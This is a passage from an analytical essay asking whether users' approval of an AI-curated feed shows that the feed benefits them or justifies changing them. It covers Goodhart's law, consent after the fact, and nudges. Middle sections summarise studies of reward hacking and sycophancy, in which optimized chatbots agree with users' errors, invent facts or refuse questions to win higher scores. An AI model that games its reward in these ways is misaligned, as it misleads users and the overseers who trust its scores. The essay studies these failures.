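Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n people have equally large errors and every pair of errors has the same correlation r. Their average is then as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

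independent people. With r = 0.1, a million people are worth about ten. With r = 0.01 they are worth about a hundred, and adding another million would make almost no difference.

Ratings collected inside an app have a further problem, because the people who respond differ from those who don't. *Missing data as data* gives an approximate formula for the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate:

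effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

Here f is the fraction of the population that responds, and ρ is the correlation between responding and the answer. Suppose a million of a service's 100 million users rate it, and ρ is 0.01. The formula gives about 100. Such errors can be large. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that a 2021 survey in India about COVID-19 vaccination had a median sample of 25,000, but its estimates were off by 37 percent on average. A designed survey of about 2,700 people was off by 14 percent.

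Better sampling can correct for who responds but not for a shift that everyone shares, because even a census would collect answers that the feed had shaped.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which optimizing a measure breaks its connection to the goal.

- *Regressional*: the measure equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also chooses large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.
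- *Extremal*: optimization pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
- *Causal*: someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, and thereby changes its relationship to the goal. A teacher who raises students' grades has not taught them anything.
- *Adversarial*: other people with goals of their own respond to the measure. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the reward.

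All four variants can affect a feed. The regressional variant always applies, because approval is never a perfect measure of benefit. The extremal variant becomes more likely as tuning continues, since enjoyment may indicate benefit among people who watch for twenty minutes a day but not among those who watch for four hours. The adversarial variant requires someone with a motive to game the measure, such as a creator who makes posts to suit the ranking. A company would also have that motive if its regulator began to reward it for good endorsement survey results.

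The causal variant fits step 4 best, especially the form Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, in which an intervention sets the measure without affecting the goal. The teacher does this to the grades, and a feed would do it to the survey by changing the standards respondents apply.

### Approval as benefit plus a shift in the judge

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that a change's approval score A is the sum of two parts. B is how much the change benefits people, and S is how far it shifts their judgment in its own favor. Across many changes, both parts vary around zero in a normal distribution (the usual bell curve), and neither helps to predict the other. Then the expected benefit of a change with approval score a is

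expected benefit = a × Var(B) / (Var(B) + Var(S))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version.

If the benefit and the shift have equal standard deviations, the expected benefit is half the approval score, or 2 for a score of 4. If the shift's standard deviation is three times the benefit's, its variance is nine times as large, and the expected benefit is one tenth of the score, or 0.4. In that second case, if the benefit has a standard deviation of 1, the probability that the change served people at all is about 66 percent, which leaves about a 34 percent chance that the benefit was negative.

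In this model, a higher approval score always means a higher expected benefit, so approval never becomes worthless as evidence. *Embedded Agency* considers this regressional variant of Goodhart's law the easiest to handle, because one can discount the score. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* doubts that it belongs under Goodhart's law, because the score still correlates with benefit. If its assumptions hold, the model supports the weak version of step 4 and rules out the strong one.

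One assumption is that the shift averages zero. Selection for approval should make it positive, so the average shift must be subtracted from the score before discounting. With equal spreads and an average shift of 3, a score of 4 suggests a benefit of (4 − 3) / 2 = 0.5. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an error does not harm the ranking when it adds the same amount to every option. The error matters if it favors the behavior that the optimization selects. But someone judging a single culture-wide change has no ranking to use, and would need to know the size of the shift.

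The formula also assumes that shift and benefit are unrelated. If the changes that do people the least good also shift their judgment the most, approval is weaker evidence of benefit than the formula implies. With standard deviations of 1 for benefit and 3 for the shift, a correlation of −1/3 between them makes approval no evidence of benefit at all, and any stronger negative correlation makes it evidence of harm.

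The bell curve matters too, because it makes huge values extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same sum of goal and error and finds only a very weak form of the law when the error follows a bell curve. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. For feeds, the most popular changes would then deserve the most suspicion if a feed can occasionally shift people's judgment by far more than it can ever benefit them, but nobody has measured whether it can.

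### Why a good restaurant's reviews still mean something

One objection is that every good business optimizes for approval. A restaurant owner tries dishes on her regular customers and keeps the ones they praise. Nobody concludes that their praise is worthless, so it may seem unfair to conclude that users' approval of a feed is.

Suppose the owner tries 100 good dishes and 100 bad ones. Her customers praise 80 of the good dishes and 20 of the bad, and she keeps those 100. Everything on the menu now gets praise, so hearing one more person praise the fish doesn't help a stranger decide whether the fish is good. But because she used the praise to choose the menu, a stranger who knows how she chose it can expect 80 percent of the dishes to be good, compared with 50 percent of the dishes she tried.

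This corrects step 5. Even if a later survey adds nothing, the changes that survived a company's tests may be better on average than those it dropped. How much better depends on what approval tracked during the tests. The restaurant's customers had roughly the same palate throughout, but a feed's tests may also reward changes that alter the people who rate them. In that case, users might approve of 95 in 100 beneficial changes and 85 in 100 harmful ones. If the company tests equal numbers of each, only 53 percent of the survivors are beneficial. If it tests nine harmful changes for every beneficial one, the share falls to 11 percent.

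Whether praise means much therefore depends on whether it is easier to win approval by serving people or by changing them. Suppose a business wants to raise its approval by 10 points. Gaining b points through better service costs b², and gaining s points by changing customers' judgment costs 9s², so each further point by the same route costs more than the last. The cheapest combination is 9 points from service and 1 from changing judgment, at a cost of 81 + 9 = 90. For a second business with the two costs reversed, the cheapest combination is 1 point from service and 9 from changing judgment. Both businesses gain the same approval, but the first has done nine times as much for its customers.

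A restaurant can win approval much more easily by cooking better than by changing its customers' tastes, because they eat there only a few times a month and can compare it with other places. A feed may have an hour of each user's day, and it can easily be tested in hundreds of versions. But the experiments on feeds found little or no effect on people's opinions, so changing users is probably hard for today's feeds too, and choosing a better video is often easier. A company would probably make the easy improvements first and rely more on changing people once those run out, so later gains in approval are more doubtful as evidence of improvement than early ones.

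Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested a similar idea on chatbots. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to give answers that score highly, usually according to a *reward model* trained on people's comparisons of answers. Shapira and colleagues proved that light optimization makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs if answers that agree score higher on average than answers that correct the user, and less if they score lower.

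They then took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. On those questions, choosing the best-scoring of several answers made agreement with the error more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the rest, it made agreement less common.

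Selection for approval can serve people on some questions and mislead them on others, and an average satisfaction score would mix the two. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person may share the misconception in the question. They did not test this, but thumbs-up buttons do collect ratings from the person who asked.

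### What happens when a score comes under pressure

Reward models let researchers observe a measure diverging from its goal. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a large reward model stood in for human judgment, and its score was called the *gold* score. They used 100,000 of its comparisons to train and check smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimized a chatbot's answers for a proxy's score, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

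With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score closely followed

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the optimized answers have moved from the original model's answers, and α and β depend on the proxy. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, and falls back to zero at d = 10. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

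Independent, normal error in the proxy would never cause this fall on its own. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal variant, in which optimization produces answers unlike any the proxy learned from. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen with a numerical example. A model gives one of two ordinary answers 98 percent of the time, and the score correctly ranks the better one higher. A third answer, which appears the other 2 percent of the time, scores highest because it triggers a scoring error. An optimizer would therefore settle on the third answer, even though someone checking typical answers would find the score useful.

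A good average correlation between score and quality is therefore a poor guide to what optimization will do, as Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) argue in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. For example, when Meta tried to train a chatbot on heart emojis, Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together. Yet when they gave predicted hearts a weight of 0.1 in training, the helpfulness score fell by 4 percent, and at a weight of 0.3 it fell by 16 percent. The chatbot also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Part of the drop in helpfulness occurred simply because effort spent on raising hearts was no longer available for raising helpfulness.

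Recent experiments show that quality need not fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models against different proxies and measured what share of the gain in score had no gain in quality behind it:

unbacked share = 1 − (gain in quality ÷ gain in score)

By the end of training, this share was between 41 and 66 percent, but quality leveled off instead of collapsing. Wang and colleagues attribute the leveling off to a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. In one run, the unbacked share rose from 7 percent early in training to 39 percent at the end, which fits the suspicion that later gains in approval are weaker evidence than early ones.

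The models also learned whatever their proxy rewarded. One proxy favored confident detail, and models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in at least 97 percent of tests. The other favored a show of diligence, and the two kinds of model trained on it left 67 and 98 percent of factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up. The models did not agree with users' mistakes more often, because neither proxy gave higher scores for doing so. Anyone judging an endorsement would therefore want to know which harmful changes the system's target rewards.

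A legal model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) did much worse. Its score rose during training as its answers grew longer and used more citations and legal jargon, but on 320 test questions it got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Human judges may be misled in similar ways. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Wen and colleagues that optimizing for human approval can make models more convincing without making them more correct.

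Collecting more judgments helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove for a simplified model that the achievable gain in true quality grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When the number of comparisons increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, that square root rises by about 40 percent. Their experiments with a much larger gold model than Gao's closely fit the predicted curve.

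In all the experiments with a gold score, the judge that defines quality stays the same while the model changes, so the researchers can see the gap between the judge's ratings and the score being optimized. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the judgments people give and what they really want. If a feed gradually changed how people judged it, their ratings would rise along with the score, and comparing the two would show no gap.

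The same difficulty limits the usual remedy of periodically retraining the proxy on fresh judgments. Under Gao's formulas and some simplifying assumptions, the added benefit of retraining k times is proportional to the logarithm of k, so going from 10 rounds to 20 helps only as much as going from 1 to 2. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also reports diminishing gains. But fresh judgments correct the proxy only if they come from people the system has not changed. Once the system has influenced Bob, his fresh ratings would favor conspiracy content.

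## Whether approval caused by an influence can justify it

The company behind the video feed could present the favorable survey as evidence that the change in what people admire was good for the country. It could also treat the survey as permission, and tell its critics that it did nothing wrong because the people it changed don't object.

A person's later approval can settle any objection to an act without being evidence that the act benefited them, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a man borrows his neighbor's ladder without asking, and the neighbor later says he doesn't mind. Most people would consider the matter settled, although the answer doesn't show that the loan did the neighbor any good. Suppose instead that a burglar takes a smoker's cigarettes, and the smoker never buys another pack and is later relieved. His relief is good evidence that the theft benefited him, but the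 burglar still had no right to the cigarettes.

Even if tuning has made the survey nearly worthless as evidence, the endorsement might still make the influence permissible, because people can consent to things that do them no good. Philosophers have debated since the early 1970s whether consent given after an act can justify it, mostly in cases involving parents and rescuers.

### Consent after the fact

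Parents restrict children for their own good, often over the children's objections. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin described this as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that the restrictions were wise. He regarded the child's future opinion as a moral limit on parental power.

A parent's wager on her child's later approval limits her only if she can't control the outcome. A mother who makes her son wear a bicycle helmet is betting on what he will think at 25, after friends, teachers and perhaps a fall have influenced him. If she could also determine his adult opinions, she could make him approve of any rule.

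Dworkin applied the parent's wager only to children. For adults, he asked which limits fully rational people would agree to in advance, much as they buy insurance. One of his examples is an enforced waiting period before some irreversible decisions. His clearest case of actual agreement is Odysseus, who orders his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas once he hears the Sirens. Odysseus's earlier judgment overrules his later one, the reverse of the parent's wager.

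Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, developed the idea into a general theory. She calls an act paternalistic if it coercively interferes with someone mainly to protect or promote that person's welfare. Such an act seems to violate a right to be left alone, and consent can waive that right. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, a critical reply, quotes her condition. The person must do one of the following:

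- explicitly consent before the interference
- explicitly consent after it
- be disposed, after it, to consent if someone asks or supplies a relevant piece of information

Without further limits, this would let an intervener justify anything by brainwashing people into consenting. Carter excludes such consent with a further condition, which Van De Veer connects to an example of brainwashing. But influence can also change the disposition in the third item. If a feed has changed what people value, it has probably changed how they would respond to learning how the ranking works. The theory therefore needs a way to tell which causes of consent disqualify it, including in cases less clear than brainwashing.

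A feed isn't paternalistic by Carter's definition, because nobody forces people to watch it and the company mainly wants higher ratings. The company has less to justify because it doesn't use force. But a company that was pursuing ratings can't say it acted for people's good, as a parent still can when her child never comes to approve of what she did.

### Objections that also apply to prior consent

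By 2009, most philosophers who mentioned subsequent consent did so only to dismiss it. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang 2009) argues that the main objections to it apply equally to prior consent. Since everyone accepts that prior consent can make an act permissible, Chwang concludes that subsequent consent can too.

Van De Veer objected that it was "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could remove a right that the person still had when the act took place. John Kleinig's view that consent requires observable behavior adds another difficulty, since people may come to accept something without telling anyone. Chwang takes no side on Kleinig's view, but he answers Van De Veer that consent gets its force from an attitude of not minding. A person who doesn't mind gives up any claim to compensation, and she can do that after the act as well as before.

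Being glad of an outcome differs from not minding the act that caused it. Suppose a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. After learning about the scorpion, the owner can be glad of the outcome and still demand payment for the bag.

By this standard, the survey about the feed measured endorsement rather than consent, because it asked whether the country is better for the change. A viewer may be glad that the feed made her less shy and still object that a company ran tests on her without telling her. Even if the survey had asked about complaints, the 80 percent could have given up only their own complaints.

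Van De Veer also objected that lightning might strike the person before he can consent, which would make the morality of the act depend on chance. Chwang replies that chance can also defeat prior consent. If someone deceives a surgeon into believing that a patient agreed to an operation, the surgeon will operate on a person who refused. If we excuse the surgeon because she reasonably believed she had consent, we should also excuse someone who reasonably expects to get consent later. Chwang's example, from John Stuart Mill, is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. A passerby who seizes him can be fairly sure that he won't mind.

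If the man still objects, The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* treats his objection as a reason not to interfere with him again. The first interference remains justified, as long as nobody knew that he would object. Applied to a feed, this view would oblige the company to stop once the user disapproved, whatever the company could reasonably have believed when it started.

Tziporah Kasachkoff asked what follows if a person is grateful for the interference at first but later regrets it, and how many such reversals should count. Chwang answers that people also change their minds beforehand, and their latest decision before the act isn't always the one to respect, for example if they refused while sober and then agreed while drunk. He considers the proposal that the most voluntary decision should count, but finds counterexamples to that too.

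Husak argues in *Paternalism and Consent* that the child's later opinion is irrelevant. In his example, a father withholds ice cream from four-year-old Billy until Billy eats his vegetables. The restriction is small and likely to work, health is clearly valuable, Billy is too young to choose well, and parents have a special duty to their children. Husak concludes that the father acts reasonably even if Billy grows up too stubborn to see it. Chwang's appeal to expectations doesn't answer this argument, because a father who can predict the stubbornness has no reason to expect consent, yet he should still withhold the ice cream.

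### Consent that the intervener selects for

Mind control is a harder case for Chwang. A mad scientist might brainwash bystanders into consenting to what he has done to them. Cult members may teach their children values that lead the children to accept a very restricted upbringing. Ordinary parents also instill many of the values that later lead their children to appreciate how they were raised.

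Chwang argues that if the victim had an opinion before the brainwashing, it counts for more than the one the brainwashing produced. If she never had one, like the cult's children, whether her consent counts depends on how it came about. Brainwashing bypasses a person's own reasoning, while the man at the bridge reasons for himself about whether he minds. Chwang leaves it to others to work out which causes of consent are acceptable. He adds that prior consent has the same problem, since the scientist could also brainwash people into consenting beforehand.

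The parallel partly holds when the intervener selects for consent. If a company tests hundreds of consent screens and keeps the one most people accept, their acceptance also deserves less weight. But the screen is separate from the service, so a regulator could ban misleading screens without changing the service, whereas an influence on people's values can itself produce the later consent. Refusing beforehand also prevents the intervention, while refusing afterward is too late for the person who refuses. The company can use those later refusals only to find influences that fewer people will refuse.

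Chwang's appeal to reasonable expectations makes this worse. Suppose a company exposes 10,000 people to a new version of its feed for a year, and 95 percent of them then say they don't mind how it has changed them. The company has good reason to expect the same answer from most other people. If a reasonable expectation of consent is enough, the company may show them the feed too. Its justification also improves as it gets better at changing people, so the mad scientist would have the best justification. Chwang can avoid this result only through his rules about which consent counts.

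Those rules might not exclude the feed. Giving priority to the earlier opinion protects natural Bob, who objected to conspiracy theories before he saw any, but not someone who grew up with the feed. The rule about causes may not help either, because a viewer watches, compares, argues with her friends and decides whom to follow, so nothing skips her reasoning. But tests had already determined which videos she would reason about.

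A stricter rule would count later consent only if people judge the intervention by standards it did not change. The consent of the man at the bridge would count, because he already wanted to live when the passerby grabbed his arm. The rule would exclude the approval of the feed's viewers, but it would also exclude anyone's gratitude for a good education, because education shapes the standards people use to judge it.

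### Being glad afterward

Later gladness can mislead even if nobody has selected for it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines people who infer what they should do from how they will feel about it later. Sometimes this works, as when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a movie, and knew she would be glad the next day if she worked. She would be glad because working really would make things go better, so her future gladness was a reliable sign of what she should do.

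Harman's main example is a couple whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. They can give him a cochlear implant, which would enable him to hear. If they don't, he will probably become a happy deaf adult, with friendships, interests and a character that deafness has shaped. His parents will love him as that person and be glad that they declined the implant. She considers this gladness entirely reasonable, but denies that it gives them a reason to decline. Their gladness will come from their love for the adult Stevie has become, and they don't yet love that adult while he is a baby. If they choose the implant, they will probably be glad of that instead.

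Harman assumes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which some deaf people strongly dispute. Her criticism of the inference doesn't depend on this assumption, because the inference ignores which life would be better. In another of her examples, which avoids the dispute, a fourteen-year-old should wait to have a child, even though if she had one now, she would love the child and wouldn't wish that she had waited.

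These cases count against a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect that you will later have a reasonable preference for it, and that you will be no worse informed or worse at judging by then. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same. But a preference can be reasonable after a person has formed an attachment and unreasonable before.

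Harman still treats future gladness as some reason to think a choice is right, unless something defeats that reason. The gladness may be unreasonable, as when a drug makes people happy with terrible decisions. It may also rest on misleading evidence, or come from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

The last two defeaters could easily apply to the feed. After ten years, some viewers will have careers as performers and friends they met through performing, and they may be unable to imagine themselves as modest people. They can be glad of the change without having made any mistake, but their gladness wouldn't show that it was for the best. Harman's closest example is someone who likes to challenge authority and is thinking of joining the Army Reserves. He expects that the army would make him respect authority and that he would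 then value that respect. Harman denies that this is a good reason to join, even though the army in her example wasn't selected for its recruits' later approval. A rule that accepts any influence if people later judge themselves better off has the same problem.

A simpler explanation would be that a fact that depends on an act can't justify that act. Harman doubts that this explains every case. Some aversions might be reasonable in the same way as some attachments. A person with such an aversion would regret taking the better option and would be glad if she had avoided it. She would then prefer the worse option whatever she did, but her preference would still be a bad guide. If such cases exist, a later judgment can mislead even when the influence did not cause it.

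### Power that produces its own acceptance

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a rule for governments that resembles Carter's exclusion of brainwashing. In his view, a state must offer each of its subjects an acceptable justification of its power, or it is merely dominating them. But a state could use that power to make people accept the justification. Williams's *critical theory principle* therefore disregards acceptance produced by the coercive power being justified.

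Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, reads the principle as an epistemic test of whether people have good grounds for what they believe. Suppose a state requires all children to attend schools that teach them that the state is just and that their teachers are the authorities on justice. When the pupils later ask why they should trust the teachers, they can only repeat what the teachers taught them. Their reasoning is circular because they rely on the teachers to establish that the teachers are reliable. Under this test, their acceptance does not help justify the state. The state might still be just, but on other grounds.

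Aytac argues that people can fail this test without being dominated. By discriminating against one group, a ruler might strengthen the favored group's sense of shared identity with her. If the favored group's members accept her rule only because of that identity, their acceptance is circular, but she has not coerced them. Aytac therefore proposes a second condition, that the ruler exercises the power, directly or indirectly, over the people whose acceptance is in question.

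Curation is seldom coercive in the narrow sense, which covers violence, threats and prohibitive costs. Users can close the app, although the study of TikTok and Instagram indicates that leaving while others stay can make them worse off. Williams also allowed for a broader sense that includes keeping people from hearing about other options. A feed that shows fewer modest people does this to a small degree, but viewers can still find such people elsewhere.

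Aytac's discussion of censorship is closer to this case. A government that censors the news knows things its subjects don't, and can use this advantage to manipulate them. Likewise, a company knows which versions of its feed changed people, while its users don't. The resemblance is weaker if the company never measured such changes, or if its employees watch the same feed and also come to admire performers. Aytac holds that when rulers and subjects share a distortion, one group isn't necessarily dominating the other.

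The principle, as a test of coercive power, therefore applies only to unusual kinds of curation, such as a state that runs the only feed and punishes people for using others. But respondents who judge the feed by standards they got from it are reasoning in a circle, even though nobody made them watch. If the company cites the survey to a regulator as its justification, the regulator can disregard the answers to the extent that the feed produced them. This will rarely mean disregarding them entirely, because families, schools and other media also shape people's standards. In an earlier book, Williams limited the principle to beliefs that people hold solely because of someone's power.

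### Whether the argument proves too much

Almost every lasting influence produces some approval of itself. Schools teach people to value schooling, and children judge their upbringing partly by what it taught them. People today endorse the abolition of slavery by the standards of a culture that abolition helped to form. If approval never counts as evidence when the influence helped to produce it, then none of these endorsements count, and approval of an AI-curated feed is no weaker as evidence than approval of a good school.

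Phipps-Morgan (2012) explains in an undergraduate thesis, *Autonomy and Paternalism*, how the philosopher Joel Feinberg defended upbringing against a similar worry. He argued that nobody can choose a character without already having one that others helped to form, so self-determination can't require a character free of outside influence. It requires that children contribute more to their own character as they grow, by examining their opinions and changing them for their own reasons. This explains how a grown child's approval can count in favor of the upbringing. But it doesn't distinguish a school from an AI-curated feed, because the feed's viewers also examine their opinions.

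A better reply is that selecting for approval differs from having approval as a side effect. A father teaches his daughter to swim so that she won't drown. She later endorses the lessons, but he would have given them even if she hadn't, and he wouldn't have switched to useless lessons that pleased her more. The company kept changes to its feed only because people approved of them. Like the five steps, this reply assumes that people who approve of the feed will also endorse their new values.

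The difference affects how strong the gratitude is as evidence, because the father did not search for lessons that would make his daughter grateful. If one change in a hundred made people grateful regardless of its other effects, a parent who tried three changes would have about a 3 percent chance of finding one, and a company that tried 500 would have about a 99 percent chance. The difference also affects whether the influence is permissible, because the father can justify the lessons without mentioning her gratitude, and she can check his reason by getting into the water. A company that selected for ratings may have no justification besides those ratings.

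But the cult is a problem for this reply. Its members may sincerely want to save their children's souls, in which case the children's later approval is a side effect, yet few people would think this approval justifies the upbringing. Selecting for approval can also be harmless. A piano teacher might drop the exercises that former pupils regret and keep those they thank her for, which seems a sensible way to improve.

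Cultures also select for approval, but without planned tests. A religion that taught its followers to despise it would soon lose them, so traditions survive partly because they made earlier generations want to pass them on. But this selection is slower than a company's tests and, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, it also worked against cultures that badly damaged their own communities.

The distinction is therefore one of degree and doesn't neatly separate education from curation, but it gives a reason to discount an endorsement more heavily when selection for approval did more to shape the influence. To apply it, an outsider would need to know why the company kept each change, and companies rarely publish that.

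Nora Ammann's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate value change focuses on the person whose values change rather than on the influencer's aims. She judges the process, not whether the new values are better, because a change in values also changes the standards for judging them. Her main criterion is how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it.

Ammann gives three examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and listens closely for weeks until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no particular interest in jazz but becomes obsessed after a recommender supplies many videos about it over a few weeks. Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate, Elsa's largely illegitimate, and Finley's a mix of both. Nobody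 coerced Finley, but the recommender served the company's income more than Finley's growth, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use.

This account deals better with the cult's children, who can't leave or redirect their upbringing, whatever their parents intend. It is less clear about ordinary families, where small children don't direct their upbringing either, and Ammann wants to test it on parenting and education. It can also rule out changes that people would have good reason to want. A commenter compared some of these to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann conceded that her standard would sometimes exclude good changes. For example, she would not press a button that made everyone in the world peaceful unless the process was legitimate for each person. She keeps the standard because she thinks giving it up would risk much worse.

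The feed's viewers can stop watching at any time, and controls such as Facebook's written requests would let them redirect it. But they will do either only if they notice how they are changing and still dislike it, and the company's tests favor changes that people come to like.

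## Whose judgment to use: before, after or without the system

Someone who distrusts the viewers' verdict on the video feed still has to judge the change by somebody's standards. She could use the standards viewers held before the feed changed them, the standards they would hold today if the feed had never existed, or some combination of these with the standards they hold now. Philosophers and economists have examined most of these options in debates about government policy, and Carroll and colleagues have examined similar ones as training targets for AI systems.

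### Asking people afterward

A *nudge* steers people's choices by changing how the options appear, without removing any of them. A cafeteria can nudge its customers toward salad, for example, by listing it first. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, explains that the aim is people's welfare, and that their own judgments are a good though imperfect test of it. He distinguishes three kinds of case:

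- *People already want the result.* Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine, but he sometimes forgets. His doctor's text messages remind him, and he is glad to get them.
- *People lack self-control and know it.* Ted smokes and wishes he had never started. When the government requires graphic images on cigarette packs, he quits, and he is glad.
- *The nudge creates or changes the preference.* If Mary's default health plan is cheap and basic, she prefers it and doesn't want to switch. If her default is expensive and comprehensive, she prefers that one.

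Luke and Ted would welcome the nudge both before and after it, so the test is easy to apply. Mary would be content with either plan, so the test doesn't show which is better, although it would still rule out a plan she disliked. Sunstein thinks the only way to choose among the remaining plans is to ask directly which one serves her better. One might also look at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. He admits that it may not be comforting if a nudge passes the test because the nudger has changed what people like, and he recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother.

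The feed's viewers are in Mary's position, except that the company has also searched for outcomes people will be content with, so the versions it keeps are likely to pass the test.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, states the test more strictly. A nudge is legitimate if the person would assent to it afterward under ideal conditions, with unlimited time, all the relevant evidence, and no biases or reasoning errors. Nobody can create these conditions, so the nudger has to estimate what the person would say. That estimate must cover the nudge itself as well as its result, because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

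Ideal conditions would correct false beliefs, but they would do much less about the feed's viewers, whose standards have changed.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. Pettigrew gives the example of a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. Whether he would agree to a nudge toward the higher amount depends on how much he cares about his retired self, and experts disagree about whether it is irrational to care very little. Pettigrew thinks the nudger should nearly always go by the worker's own view of what is rational.

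Fabian and Dold (2022) object in *Agentic preferences* that approval after the fact can license plain manipulation. They discuss a proposal to give cafeteria customers smaller plates, on the theory that large plates create an illusion that makes people take too much. Customers were just as satisfied with the smaller plates. But people also judge from the size of a plate how much food is normal, so smaller plates might introduce a bias rather than remove one. The customers' satisfaction is consistent with either explanation, and the survey about the feed is similarly ambiguous.

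Fabian and Dold would instead respect "agentic" preferences, which people form by pursuing an ideal, noticing how it feels and adjusting. A would-be astronaut who keeps skipping the gym but loves her astrochemistry course may learn that she would rather do research on the ground. These preferences are fairly stable, so the standard excludes a taste that changes with plate size. The standard would be less useful for judging the feed, because a viewer may spend years learning to perform, adjusting as she goes, and end up with a stable preference for that life even though her original ideal came from the feed.

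The economist Robert Sugden raises a more basic objection in a reply to Sunstein. He discusses another of Sunstein's examples, in which a man named Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor can stress what he might lose by refusing it or what he might lose by having it, and Thomas will follow the advice and be content either way. Sugden argues that if Thomas's judgment depends on how the doctor presents the choice, nobody can use that judgment to decide how the doctor should present it.

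His contentment may not last either. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that frames the choice the opposite way, and wish he had refused. To rank his two judgments, an assessor would need to know some preference of his that doesn't depend on presentation. Sugden considers the idea of such preferences psychologically ungrounded. If he is right, an assessor can't expect to find the viewers' real opinion of display by removing the feed's influence, because they may have no opinion independent of that influence.

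### Asking before as well as after

The problem is greatest for what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, such as falling in love for the first time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, they teach people what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and change their core preferences and goals. Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test has no unique answer for such experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They add that comparing welfare directly might settle the matter, but that there are serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared.

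Pettigrew describes two versions of a man's choice about whether to adopt a child, with numbers for how much the man values being a parent and being child-free. In *Happy Parent*, he slightly prefers to remain child-free, but if he adopts, he will love the child and value parenthood enormously. In *Unhappy Parent*, he slightly prefers to become a parent, but if he adopts, he will come to value both lives very little, though parenthood still a bit more. In both versions, his values won't change if he doesn't adopt.

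| Case and time | Value of child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Suppose the government nudges the man in Happy Parent to adopt. He is glad afterward, so the nudge passes the test. Yet the government steered him toward something he didn't want, knowing that adopting would make him want it. The obvious fix is to require his assent both before and after. He would have objected beforehand, so the nudge now fails.

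The repair fails in Unhappy Parent. The man values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120 beforehand, and at 12 and 8 afterward. He prefers parenthood both times, so a nudge to adopt passes both times. But he has exchanged a life he would have gone on valuing at 120 for one he values at 12. His preference at each time shows only which life he values more, not how far his valuation of either has fallen.

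The same thing could happen with the feed. Shy viewers might want to become more outgoing and later be glad they had, even if the feed had also made them less satisfied with any kind of life. A researcher who asked them only whether they preferred the change would get a favorable answer both before and after it.

### Weighing earlier and later values

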